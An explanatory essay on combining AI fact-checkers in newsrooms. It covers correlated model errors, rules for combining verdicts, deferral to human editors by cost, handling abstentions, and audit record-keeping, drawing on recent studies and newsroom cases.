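A newsroom that doesn't want to rely on one checker can add a second model. This helps only if the second model correctly judges claims that the first gets wrong or leaves unjudged, so it must know enough to judge them and make its own mistakes on different claims.

Suppose two checkers accept false claims at rates $a_1$ and $a_2$. The share of false claims that both accept is

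$$a_1a_2+\phi\sqrt{a_1(1-a_1)\,a_2(1-a_2)}$$

where $\phi$ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently. If each checker accepts 5% of false claims, both accept only 0.25% when $\phi = 0$, but 2.15% when $\phi = 0.4$. At $\phi = 1$ they accept exactly the same claims, and the second checker adds nothing.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On HELM, which has 71 models and four options per question, the average across pairs was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked at random among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

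Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same architecture. But on HELM, accuracy mattered more than a shared company, which added only about 2 points. The study's regression coefficients give a predicted agreement of 74% for two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. This makes choosing a checker harder, because the more accurate models also tend to share more mistakes. Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee different errors either. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues know of no public statement linking the two.

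Multiple-choice questions probably overstate how much models' errors overlap in open text. A model has to pick from a short list that includes only a few wrong answers, some closer to the truth than others. A model writing freely can be wrong in many more ways, which fits the 9.6% overlap that Tan and colleagues found in free-text answers. That figure isn't directly comparable with the multiple-choice one, though, because it also counts questions that the second model may have answered correctly.

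Some errors in open text do recur across models. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined the non-existent components that models invented when writing Rust code. Of the invented modules, 55% came from more than one model, compared with only 25% of the other inventions. The paper suggests that gaps in the training data cause the shared inventions.

A checker chooses from a fixed set of verdicts, even when the article it checks is free-form text. If only one wrong verdict is possible, two checkers that are both wrong about a claim must agree, so the measure used by Kim and colleagues would always be 100%. The relevant measure for fact-checking is how often two checkers are wrong about the same claims.

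*HalluScore* (2026) compared the questions on which models gave false answers. The overlap was 62% to 67% for pairs within the Claude, DeepSeek and Grok families, but often below 35% between GPT-5 and other models. A more accurate model can overlap less with the others on this measure simply because it makes fewer mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured $\phi$ directly for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o. Each model read a sentence and decided whether a second sentence followed from it, contradicted it or did neither, which is close to checking a claim against a search result. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes,

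$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

where $k$ is the number of models and $\bar\phi$ the average correlation. Nine models come to 2.2 votes. By the same formula, two models come to about 1.4.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The majority vote scored 72.0%, about the same as the best single model at 71.8%, and on a second set of sentences the best single model scored 6.5 points higher than the majority.

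These correlations may be higher than they would be for news claims. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree and took the majority view of 100 annotators as the right answer, so some of the shared errors are shared interpretations of ambiguous sentences. A claim that a tennis final took place on 20 January is less ambiguous.

Choosing a different model reduces the correlation between judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.24 between different judges, compared with 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training. But its ten judges were still correlated enough that they were worth only 3.5 independent ones.

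A second model's competence may matter more than how much it differs from the first. Tan and colleagues combined Qwen2.5-7B's internal states with those of each of four second models to detect errors that Qwen2.5-7B repeated on science questions. This table shows the AUROC for each second model.

| Size of second model | Another Qwen model | A Llama model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 0.836 | 0.845 |
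| 70 or 72 billion parameters | 0.869 | 0.879 |

Switching to the larger model added about 0.033, and switching to the other family added about 0.010. These figures come from one generator and one set of questions, but they suggest that a newsroom shouldn't accept a much weaker checker just to get one from a different family.

A weak checker can also reject a better model's correct answers. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading others. This method overestimated models less accurate than the one supplying the key, because they shared some of its errors, and underestimated more accurate models, because their correct answers counted as wrong wherever the key was wrong.

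### Another model or another look

A fair test of a second model must compare it with running the first model again. Song Tae-Eun did this in *When Does a Second Model Help?*. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, and planted five errors in each. Claude then reviewed them in fresh sessions, as did GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the 150 planted errors.

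| Two reviews | Planted errors found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 | 56.7% |
| Claude twice | 64 of 150 | 42.7% |

The mixed pair's 14-point gain over two Claude reviews is significant ($p = 0.006$ after correction for multiple tests). However, two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair. On the 29 pieces where no review failed, the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Much of the gain may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer.

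The two models' misses also overlapped. In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found, for a total of 85. If their misses had been independent, both would have found about 24 of the same errors, and the total would have been 96. The correlation is 0.31, between the averages in the two studies of judges.

Adding a third reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%. The weakest reviewer, Flash, did no better than Claude did reviewing its own work. Flash's F1 score was 24.0% or 27.0%, depending on whether it saw the original request, and Claude's was 28.6%.

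Claude was the best reviewer of its own code, but on the tutorials, which are closer to news, all three other models scored higher than Claude did in any form of self-review, with F1 scores of 30.1% to 42.1% against 17.4% to 24.5%. There were only ten tutorials, and Song didn't test this difference for significance.

The side experiment tested the models on 12 news articles in which the fact-checking site PolitiFact had identified 43 errors. Over three reviews of each article, Claude found 55.8% of these errors, GPT-5.4 found 76.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash found 51.2%. Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 86.0%, four more errors than GPT-5.4 alone, but this took twice as many reviews. Adding Flash raised the total by one error.

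Precision was much worse. Only 12.7% to 15.5% of the findings matched a listed error, so an editor would have to read six to eight findings for each match. Some of the unmatched findings may be errors that PolitiFact didn't list.

The main experiment's records have serious problems. The records of Claude's reviews contain no raw output, so nobody can check them. Song excluded one run in which Claude reviewed its own work in the original session, because 92% of the descriptions of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files. Song also excluded 14 failed calls to the other models.

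Nobody checked the matching program by hand either. It compared the findings with descriptions in Korean, but in the headline run Claude wrote 20 of the 30 reviews in English. The program may have missed some of Claude's correct findings, which would exaggerate the benefit of adding GPT-5.4.

Claude's results also varied a lot, as it found 56, 37 and 29 errors in its three runs. Even so, every mixed pair found more errors than any pair of Claude reviews. But when Song repeated the comparison on another benchmark's published results, from models of early 2024, the mixed pair found only 0.5 points more errors, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to 2.2.

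### Rules for combining two verdicts

A newsroom with two checkers needs a rule for combining their verdicts. The choice of rule matters a lot for the 697 claims from GPT-4o's articles. One possible rule is to confirm a claim only if both GPT-4o and GLM-4 judge it true.

At temperature 0, GPT-4o accepted 29 of the false claims and GLM-4 accepted 8, so the number of false claims that both models accepted is between 0 and 8. Of the 165 true claims, GPT-4o confirmed 143 and GLM-4 confirmed 136, so the number that both confirmed is at least $143 + 136 - 165 = 114$ and at most 136.

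The ranges in this table are calculated in the same way from the totals that Yao and colleagues published.

| Rule for confirming a claim | False claims accepted | True claims confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o judges it true | 29 | 143 |
| GLM-4 judges it true | 8 | 136 |
| Both judge it true | 0 to 8 | 114 to 136 |
| Either judges it true | 29 to 37 | 143 to 165 |

Requiring both models to accept a claim removes at least 21 of GPT-4o's 29 false acceptances, but using GLM-4 alone also removes 21. Compared with GLM-4 alone, requiring both at best eliminates the remaining 8 false acceptances and loses no true claims. At worst, it eliminates none and loses 22 true claims, so the newsroom pays for a second model and gets worse results.

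The case for the rule is weaker for GLM-4's articles. GPT-4o alone accepted 8 of their false claims and confirmed 94 of their 103 true ones. GLM-4 confirmed only 86 of the true claims, so requiring its agreement would lose at least 8 of GPT-4o's confirmations. The reduction in false acceptances is again unknown.

To choose between the rules, one has to know which claims each model got wrong. Let $x$ be the number of false claims that both models accepted and $y$ the number of true claims that both confirmed. If publishing one false claim does as much harm as failing to confirm $c$ true ones, requiring both beats GLM-4 alone on GPT-4o's claims when

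$$c\,(8-x) > 136-y$$

Suppose $y$ is 118, about what we would expect if the models' verdicts were independent. If the models share 2 false acceptances, requiring both is better as long as $c$ is more than 3. If they share 7, $c$ has to be more than 18. The published totals are compatible with either case.

Anyone testing two checkers should publish how often each combination of their answers occurs, because nobody can recover this from each model's totals. Each model can answer "true", "false" or nothing, so there are nine combinations for true claims and nine for false ones. The 18 missing counts would fit in a small table.

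A pipeline can flag a claim if either model calls it false. Of the false claims in GPT-4o's articles, GPT-4o rejected 206 and GLM-4 rejected 149 (counting correct verdicts with wrong reasons). This rule would flag between 206 and 355 false claims, while wrongly flagging 4 to 8 true ones. The possible benefit is large because both models abstained so often. GLM-4 would add a lot if it mostly rejected claims on which GPT-4o had abstained, but almost nothing if it rejected the same claims as GPT-4o.

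Some pipelines average scores instead of counting verdicts. In *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026), two models from different families rate how strongly the evidence contradicts each claim, from 0 to 1. The system averages the two ratings but leaves out any model whose search returned nothing, so that an empty search doesn't count as disproof. With averaging, a high rating from one model could outweigh a low one from the other. If the threshold for flagging a claim were 0.5, for example, ratings of 0.9 and 0.3 would flag it because they average 0.6.

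The system scores a whole summary by its most contradicted claim. That is sensible if a single false claim is enough to hold a story back, but it makes longer stories more likely to be flagged wrongly. If an accurate story had 15 claims, each with an independent 2% chance of a wrong flag, the system would hold it back 26% of the time.

### Checkers that aren't language models

Since language models share so many errors, a checker that works differently might be more useful, but a different form of output isn't enough. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. On the most confident errors of one of them, Jev, language models gave the same answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the other, Perplexity's Decider,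 the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%, but the Decider is itself a fine-tuned language model.

The tasks included grading essays and rating chatbot replies, and human ratings were treated as the correct answers. Some of the shared errors may therefore reflect models applying a stricter standard than the raters did. Still, letting a decision model answer first and passing its uncertain cases to a language model raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge. The decision models' clear advantage was cost, since the language models were 16 to 357 times as expensive.

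A program with fixed rules did better as a partner in Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*. They studied numbers in papers by AI research agents, which run experiments and write up the results. The program contains no language model and checks each number in three steps:

1. It searches the agent's result files for a value that matches the number after rounding.
2. It compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels around the value in the file.
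3. It repeats the comparison with up to ten slightly altered numbers, and certifies the original only if it matches better than all of them.

A checker needs to confirm what each number refers to as well as find it in the files. Of the 53 unsupported numbers that human annotators identified, 47 appeared in the files but belonged to another experiment, measure or run. For example, a paper might report a standard deviation as a mean. The search snippet that listed Bruce Liu with the wrong concerto contained a similar error.

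The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same task, along with the best-matching entries from the files. The table covers the 129 numbers they hadn't used to tune any method. The last column is calculated by subtraction.

| Checker | Supported numbers accepted (of 94) | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 51 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91 | 11 |
| Both | 51 | 1 |

Alfaqeeh and colleagues published the number of unsupported claims that both the program and Claude accepted, a figure that is missing for GPT-4o and GLM-4. The totals alone would have allowed anything from 0 to 6. The number was 1, and independent errors would give about 2, so there is no sign that the two checkers were making the same mistakes. With so few errors, some correlation is still possible. The checkers also weren't entirely separate, because Claude saw only the entries that the program had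 found.

Requiring both checkers to accept a number is a clear improvement on the program alone here, since it removes five of the six wrong acceptances and loses no correct ones. Compared with Claude alone, it removes ten wrong acceptances but loses 40 correct ones. Accepting a number if either checker did would be a bad rule, because the program accepted no supported number that Claude had missed. The program also shouldn't be able to reject a number by itself, since by calculation 43 of the 72 numbers it did not certify were supported.

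When a reliable check of another kind exists, giving it one vote among many wastes it. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven language models vote on whether pieces of code were correct, then replaced one vote with the result of running a fifth of the code's tests. One vote can change the outcome only when the models split four to three, so the tests had to run on only 16.2% of cases. Replacing a vote on the majority side raised accuracy from 82.4% to 85.6%, but using the tests alone gave 87.6%. The tests had an advantage because they were part of the full set that defined correctness, but the vote still let the models overrule a more accurate check.

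A program can check some news against published records, though news has no equivalent of running the code. Tennis tournaments publish dates, venues and scores, and election offices publish vote counts. A program that looked up the 2024 Australian Open women's final could reject 20 January as its date, regardless of what GPT-4o and GLM-4 had learned in training. It would have to match the date to the right event, as the program for research papers does, because a search for "20 January" would find many other matches played that day. It would also abstain on the Watertown rave and on most of the local claims that the language models already leave unjudged.

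## Deciding which verdicts to act on and which to send to an editor

However many checkers a newsroom combines, some of their verdicts will be wrong and some claims will get no verdict. An editor could check everything by hand, but then the checkers would save no time. The standard rule is to act on a verdict without review when the expected cost of a mistake is lower than the cost of a review:

$$r \times c_{\text{error}} < c_{\text{review}}$$

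Here $r$ is the chance that the verdict is wrong, $c_{\text{error}}$ is the cost of a wrong verdict, and $c_{\text{review}}$ is the cost of having a person check it. For example, if a mistake costs as much as 20 reviews, a verdict needs review when its chance of being wrong is above 5%.

Accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one rarely do equal harm, so each verdict needs its own threshold for going to an editor. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) applies separate thresholds to a program that predicts whether the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. In the paper's illustration, missing a dangerous day counts 100 times as much as an expert review, and a false alarm counts 3 times as much. A prediction of "safe" therefore goes to an expert if its chance of being wrong is above 1%, and a prediction of "dangerous" only if it is above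 33%.

With the same costs, a newsroom would review "true" verdicts with more than a 1% chance of being wrong and "false" verdicts with more than a 33% chance. Real costs depend on the story. Printing the wrong seed for a tennis player needs a one-line correction, while a false accusation against a named person could lead to a lawsuit.

The time a review takes also varies widely. For *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (2026), Christoph Trattner asked three Norwegian news organisations how much effort they spend checking AI output. At the daily Bergens Tidende, a model writes short versions of finished stories. An editor there estimated that the story's reporter needs between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to check the short version, and that a second check by an editor adds a minute or two. Writing it by hand takes three to five minutes. Nobody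 timed any of this, and Bergens Tidende helps fund Trattner's research centre.

*Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026) says that a fact-checker who starts from nothing may need hours or days to check a claim. Suppose a false acceptance does as much harm as losing ten hours of work. A two-minute check is then worthwhile if the chance of error is above 0.3%, but a three-hour check is worthwhile only if it is above 30%.

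Editors make mistakes too, and Yu and colleagues add the expected cost of these to the cost of a review. For a "true" verdict, the full cost of sending it to an editor who is right with probability $a$ is

$$c_{\text{review}} + (1-a)\left[r\,c_{\text{FA}} + (1-r)\,c_{\text{FR}}\right]$$

where $c_{\text{FA}}$ and $c_{\text{FR}}$ are the costs of a false acceptance and a false rejection. With costs of 100 and 3 reviews, the threshold for a "true" verdict is 1% if the editor is never wrong and 2% if the editor is right 80% of the time.

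### Estimating the chance of error

A simple way to estimate $r$ is to label a sample of the newsroom's own claims and count how often each kind of verdict is wrong. Pavlíček and colleagues, summarising earlier research, warn that a model's stated confidence is unreliable, although it is easier to collect.

A more elaborate estimate may not help either. Yu and colleagues trained a model on six kinds of uncertainty signal to predict the river program's mistakes. It ranked them slightly better than the program's own confidence did, but acting on it required more reviews, 0.567 a day against 0.416. A 1% threshold requires accurate estimates of very small risks, and they had only 1,195 days of training data. A newsroom with a few hundred labelled claims would have the same difficulty.

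Error rates measured on one kind of news may not apply to another. When a case looked unlike the training data, the river system put the chance of error at 50% or more, which usually meant sending the case to an expert. At ten other river stations, this happened with every case. A newsroom that has measured its checker only on national sport should likewise have people review its verdicts on council meetings until it has labelled some of those.

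A newsroom can also make the checker stricter. Arya and colleagues built a system that searches the web and accepts a claim if a large enough share of the evidence supports it. They compared it with seven professional fact-checkers on 174 claims less than a day old. When the system required 75% of the evidence to support a claim, the fact-checkers also considered 88% of the claims it accepted to be supported. They disagreed with about one acceptance in eight, so skipping review makes sense only if a newsroom would rather let one false claim through than review about eight claims. The test claims were possible misinformation, so the error rate among accepted claims would probably be lower on ordinary news.

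### Abstentions as evidence

An abstention can be evidence that a claim is false. When GPT-4o checked its own 697 claims from memory, 297 of its 315 abstentions were on false claims. Treating every abstention as "false" would have given the right answer on 646 claims, or 93%. With search results, GPT-4o was right on 71% of claims, or 83% if its remaining abstentions also count as "false". These percentages are calculated from counts published by Yao and colleagues.

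When GPT-4o judged claims from memory, it abstained on 56% of false claims and 11% of true ones, so an abstention multiplied the odds that a claim was false by about 5. With search results, it abstained on 16% of false claims and 18% of true ones, so an abstention was almost no evidence either way. This is probably because GPT-4o's memory covered the background facts that made up many of the true claims but not the invented events. With search results, its abstentions probably depended more on whether Google had returned anything useful.

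A newsroom that treated abstentions as "false" would reject many of its own exclusives, because true new events are also missing from the model's training data. A council vote from last night would be missing from GPT-4o's training data, just as the invented rave in Watertown is.

Some abstentions, like the one on the Labor Day claim described earlier, come from the surrounding software and don't mean that the model was unfamiliar with the event. Pavlíček and colleagues found that their pipeline's rules for overturning verdicts lowered accuracy on real-world claims by six percentage points, to 65.0%.

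Someone also has to check the claims a system declines to judge. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) reports a system that declined to judge only 6 of 95 claims and was right in 97.8% of its verdicts on the rest (2 mistakes). At GPT-4o's abstention rate, a person would have had to check about 43 of the 95. Pavlíček and colleagues point out that when declined cases go to another decision maker, evaluation should cover the output of the whole system.

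### The same checker on mostly true news

About three-quarters of the claims in the news study were false, far more than a newsroom would normally see. Suppose instead that a newsroom checks 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. This table applies GPT-4o's rates on its own claims to that mix, assuming the rates carry over.

| GPT-4o's response | From memory | Of these, false claims | With search results | Of these, false claims |
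|---|---|---|---|---|
| "True" | 826 | 3 | 651 | 6 |
| "False" | 42 | 19 | 174 | 36 |
| Abstention | 132 | 28 | 175 | 8 |

Without search results, GPT-4o flags 42 claims as false, but 23 of them are true. Those 23 are only 2.4% of the 950 true claims, but they make up more than half of the flags. In the original test, only 1.9% of its "false" verdicts were wrong. With search results, it catches nearly twice as many false claims but also flags 138 true ones, so about four in five flags are wrong.

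The "true" verdicts are much more reliable here. In the original test 17% of them were wrong, but here about 1 in 300 are wrong when the model works from memory and 1 in 100 when it has search results. Under the cost rule, "true" verdicts from memory can pass without review unless accepting a false claim costs more than about 300 reviews.

Having an editor review the model's 826 "true" verdicts could lower accuracy. Yu and colleagues show that review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on the cases reviewed. An editor who is right 95% of the time would make about 41 mistakes on these verdicts, while the model made only 3. Most of the editor's mistakes would be false rejections, which may be easy to correct.

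To compare the overall burden, suppose a false acceptance is as bad as 100 reviews, editors make no mistakes, and they review every claim except those with a "true" verdict. The totals below are per 1,000 claims.

| Policy | Reviews | False claims published | Total cost, in reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything unchecked | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Use GPT-4o from memory | 174 | 2.7 | 447 |
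| Use GPT-4o with search results | 349 | 6.4 | 988 |

On these figures, using GPT-4o with search results is hardly better than having an editor review every claim. This is only weak evidence against search, because the table's assumption probably favours the model's memory. Many of the true claims in the test were old background facts, while real news contains more true claims about new events, which a model can often confirm by searching but not from memory.

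If half of the 950 true claims reported new events and GPT-4o, working from memory, abstained on all of those, it would abstain on about 555 claims in total. Of these, 5% would be false, the same share as in the whole collection, so an abstention would be no evidence that the claim was false. Treating every abstention as a "false" verdict would reject 527 true claims.

### What makes generated misinformation costly to check

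In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how much work false articles create for the people who check them. They sent 5,880 requests for misleading articles to seven models, using seven prompting methods. Half the requests were for an invented story on a given topic, and half were for a distorted version of a real article.

GPT-5.2 then rated each article from 1 to 5 on five qualities:

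- how many specific, checkable claims it contains
- how much harm it could do if people believed it
- how credible its sources appear
- how closely it resembles real journalism
- how much effort it would take to verify

On the last scale, 1 means that someone could debunk the article in under a minute, 3 means that it would take hours of research, and 5 means that several claims need an expert and some of those may be impossible to verify. The ratings are estimates of effort, since nobody timed a person checking the articles. Two people rated 100 of the articles, and GPT-5.2's ratings matched theirs reasonably well.

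The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 check the articles with web search. An average article cost 1.45 US cents to generate and 17.86 cents to check, about 12 times as much. The ratio ranged from 3.6 for articles by Gemini 3.1 Pro to 169 for those by Grok 4.1 Fast, mostly because the models' generation costs differ. Still, checking 200 articles a day would cost only about $36 a day. Paying people to review the claims that Claude can't settle would probably cost more.

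With six of the seven methods, articles invented from nothing looked harder to verify than distorted versions of real ones. The invented articles often combined real institutions, such as the Federal Reserve, with made-up people and contact details. An agent can easily confirm that the Federal Reserve exists, but it can't prove that a supposed economist never made a remark. Articles rated as taking more effort to verify also tended to contain more claims for which the agent found too little evidence.

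Distorted articles pose a different risk because they keep most of the original facts. With one method, the agent found support for 83% of their claims, so a pipeline that passes a story when most of its claims check out would let such an article through.

### Which claims to send where

The table below applies the cost rule to the evidence from this and earlier sections. It is a proposal, and nobody has tested it as a complete system.

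| Claim | Route |
|---|---|
| Lasting, well-documented fact that the checker judges true, such as Sabalenka's nationality | Pass automatically, with random spot checks |
| Date, venue, score or official figure | A program that looks up the published record |
| National event on which the checker abstains | A different checker with search results, then an editor if it also abstains |
| Any other claim that the checker judges false | The reporter, who sees the checker's reasons before anyone removes the claim |
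| Local event with no independent coverage | A person who can contact the organiser or the town office |
| Quotation | A person with the recording, transcript or notes |
| Damaging statement about a named person | An editor, whatever the verdict |

Numerical claims get their own route partly because language models have more trouble verifying them than other claims, a finding cited in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026).

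Claims about local events should usually go straight to an editor. GPT-4o and GLM-4 mostly abstained on them, and a second language model is unlikely to know more about a party in a Watertown park. People can also check a claim when no evidence against it exists. Struß and colleagues describe how human fact-checkers trace a claim to its source, then assess the source and whether the claim reports it accurately.

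A model's verdict on a quotation is of little use unless the model has a record of what the person said. In an example from Yao and colleagues, an article quoted Naomi Osaka celebrating victory in the 2024 Australian Open final. The checker flagged the quotation as seemingly incorrect because the tournament takes place in January, so the victory wouldn't be recent. The verdict was right, since Osaka hadn't played in that final, but the checker's reason was irrelevant and would also have led it to reject a real quotation from the winner.

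Two cases from 2026 show how invented quotations get published. In February, the technology site Ars Technica retracted a story because an AI tool had made up quotations in it (*Editor's Note*, 2026). The site later fired the reporter, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*. In March, the publisher Mediahuis suspended Peter Vandermeersch, the former head of its Irish business, over invented quotations in his newsletters. The Journal's *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist for using fabricated quotes produced by AI* reports that he had relied on summaries by language models, "trusting they were accurate".

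Ars Technica already had a written policy, and its editor's note says that publishing the quotations violated that policy. A pipeline could enforce such a policy by holding every quotation until someone attaches the recording or document it came from.

### How newsrooms divide the work

Trattner describes a system already in use at VG, Norway's largest newspaper, in which one model proposes headlines and search terms for about 200 new articles a day and a second model checks the proposals before they reach a journalist. In October 2026, the second model rejected about one in six proposals across all the newsrooms using the system. A journalist checks the rest, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

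Putting the cheapest checker first makes sense under the cost rule, especially if a wrong rejection only makes the first model try again. It would be riskier if the second model could delete a true claim from a story. The VG figure doesn't show how many of the rejections were justified.

Other organisations also leave the final decision to people. The European Journalism Observatory's *Fact-checking* describes interviews with fact-checkers and guidelines from 18 fact-checking organisations, which treat AI as a supporting tool and keep people responsible. Sourcebase News, a publication announced in October 2026, plans to publish some articles that begin as AI-generated text. Kessler (2026), in *We're Putting Our Reputations on the Line*, says experienced journalists will edit and verify these articles.

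Mike Caulfield, who builds fact-checking tools, disagrees that people should do the checking. In *Manual fact-checking is over* (2026), he describes an AI agent that checked 82 photographs from X overnight. He thinks not one person in a thousand could match its results. However, he built the agent and graded its work himself, and many of its checks relied on earlier checks by people. His experience supports trying a capable agent with search before calling an editor, but it is weak evidence that an agent can check claims about local events nobody has reported on.

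When editors can't review every claim on their list in time, they should start with those where a review is expected to save the most, $r \times c_{\text{error}} - c_{\text{review}}$. Yu and colleagues show that in this order, each review saves no more than the one before. Der Spiegel's fact-checkers long ago made a similar choice by judgement. According to Digiday, when they had only about 30 minutes before publication, they prioritised facts such as dates, names, quotations and the trustworthiness of sources.

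The Online News Association's *Case Study* describes a prototype the magazine later built, which gives each statement in an article a confidence score and sends the low-scoring ones to fact-checkers. This saves time, but an error the model learned in training can also score high, so some high-scoring statements need checking too.

### Records for an audit

Spot checks of automatically passed claims have to be large to be informative. If 1 in 300 of these claims is wrong, a random sample of 100 will contain no errors about 72% of the time. Someone would have to check about 900 claims without finding a mistake to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 300. A small newsroom could check that many over several months, as long as it doesn't change the checker in the meantime.

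For every claim, the newsroom should keep:

- the original sentence, the reworded claim and the version of the article
- the exact versions of the generator and checker, with the settings and full prompt
- the search queries and the text of the results that the checker received
- the checker's complete response, the verdict that the software took from it, and any rule that changed the verdict
- the reviewer's name, decision, evidence and time taken

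Pavlíček and colleagues kept the passages the model had read for each verdict, so they could tell missing evidence from evidence the model had misjudged. Rerunning the check later is a poor substitute for saving these passages, because they found that identical requests could receive different verdicts. An auditor also needs the original sentence to detect a badly reworded claim, as with "the first shark attack" in Maine.

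Records of which text a model wrote also help a newsroom disclose its use of AI. DW's *Germany's media rocked by AI scandal* (2026) reports that in June 2026 two German outlets had to delete articles because they had used AI without disclosing it.

The time reviewers take gives the newsroom its own figure for $c_{\text{review}}$, which none of the organisations that Trattner asked had measured. Their decisions also show how often "false" verdicts are wrong. No reviewer sees the claims that pass automatically, so the newsroom has to use the spot checks to estimate how often those claims are wrong.
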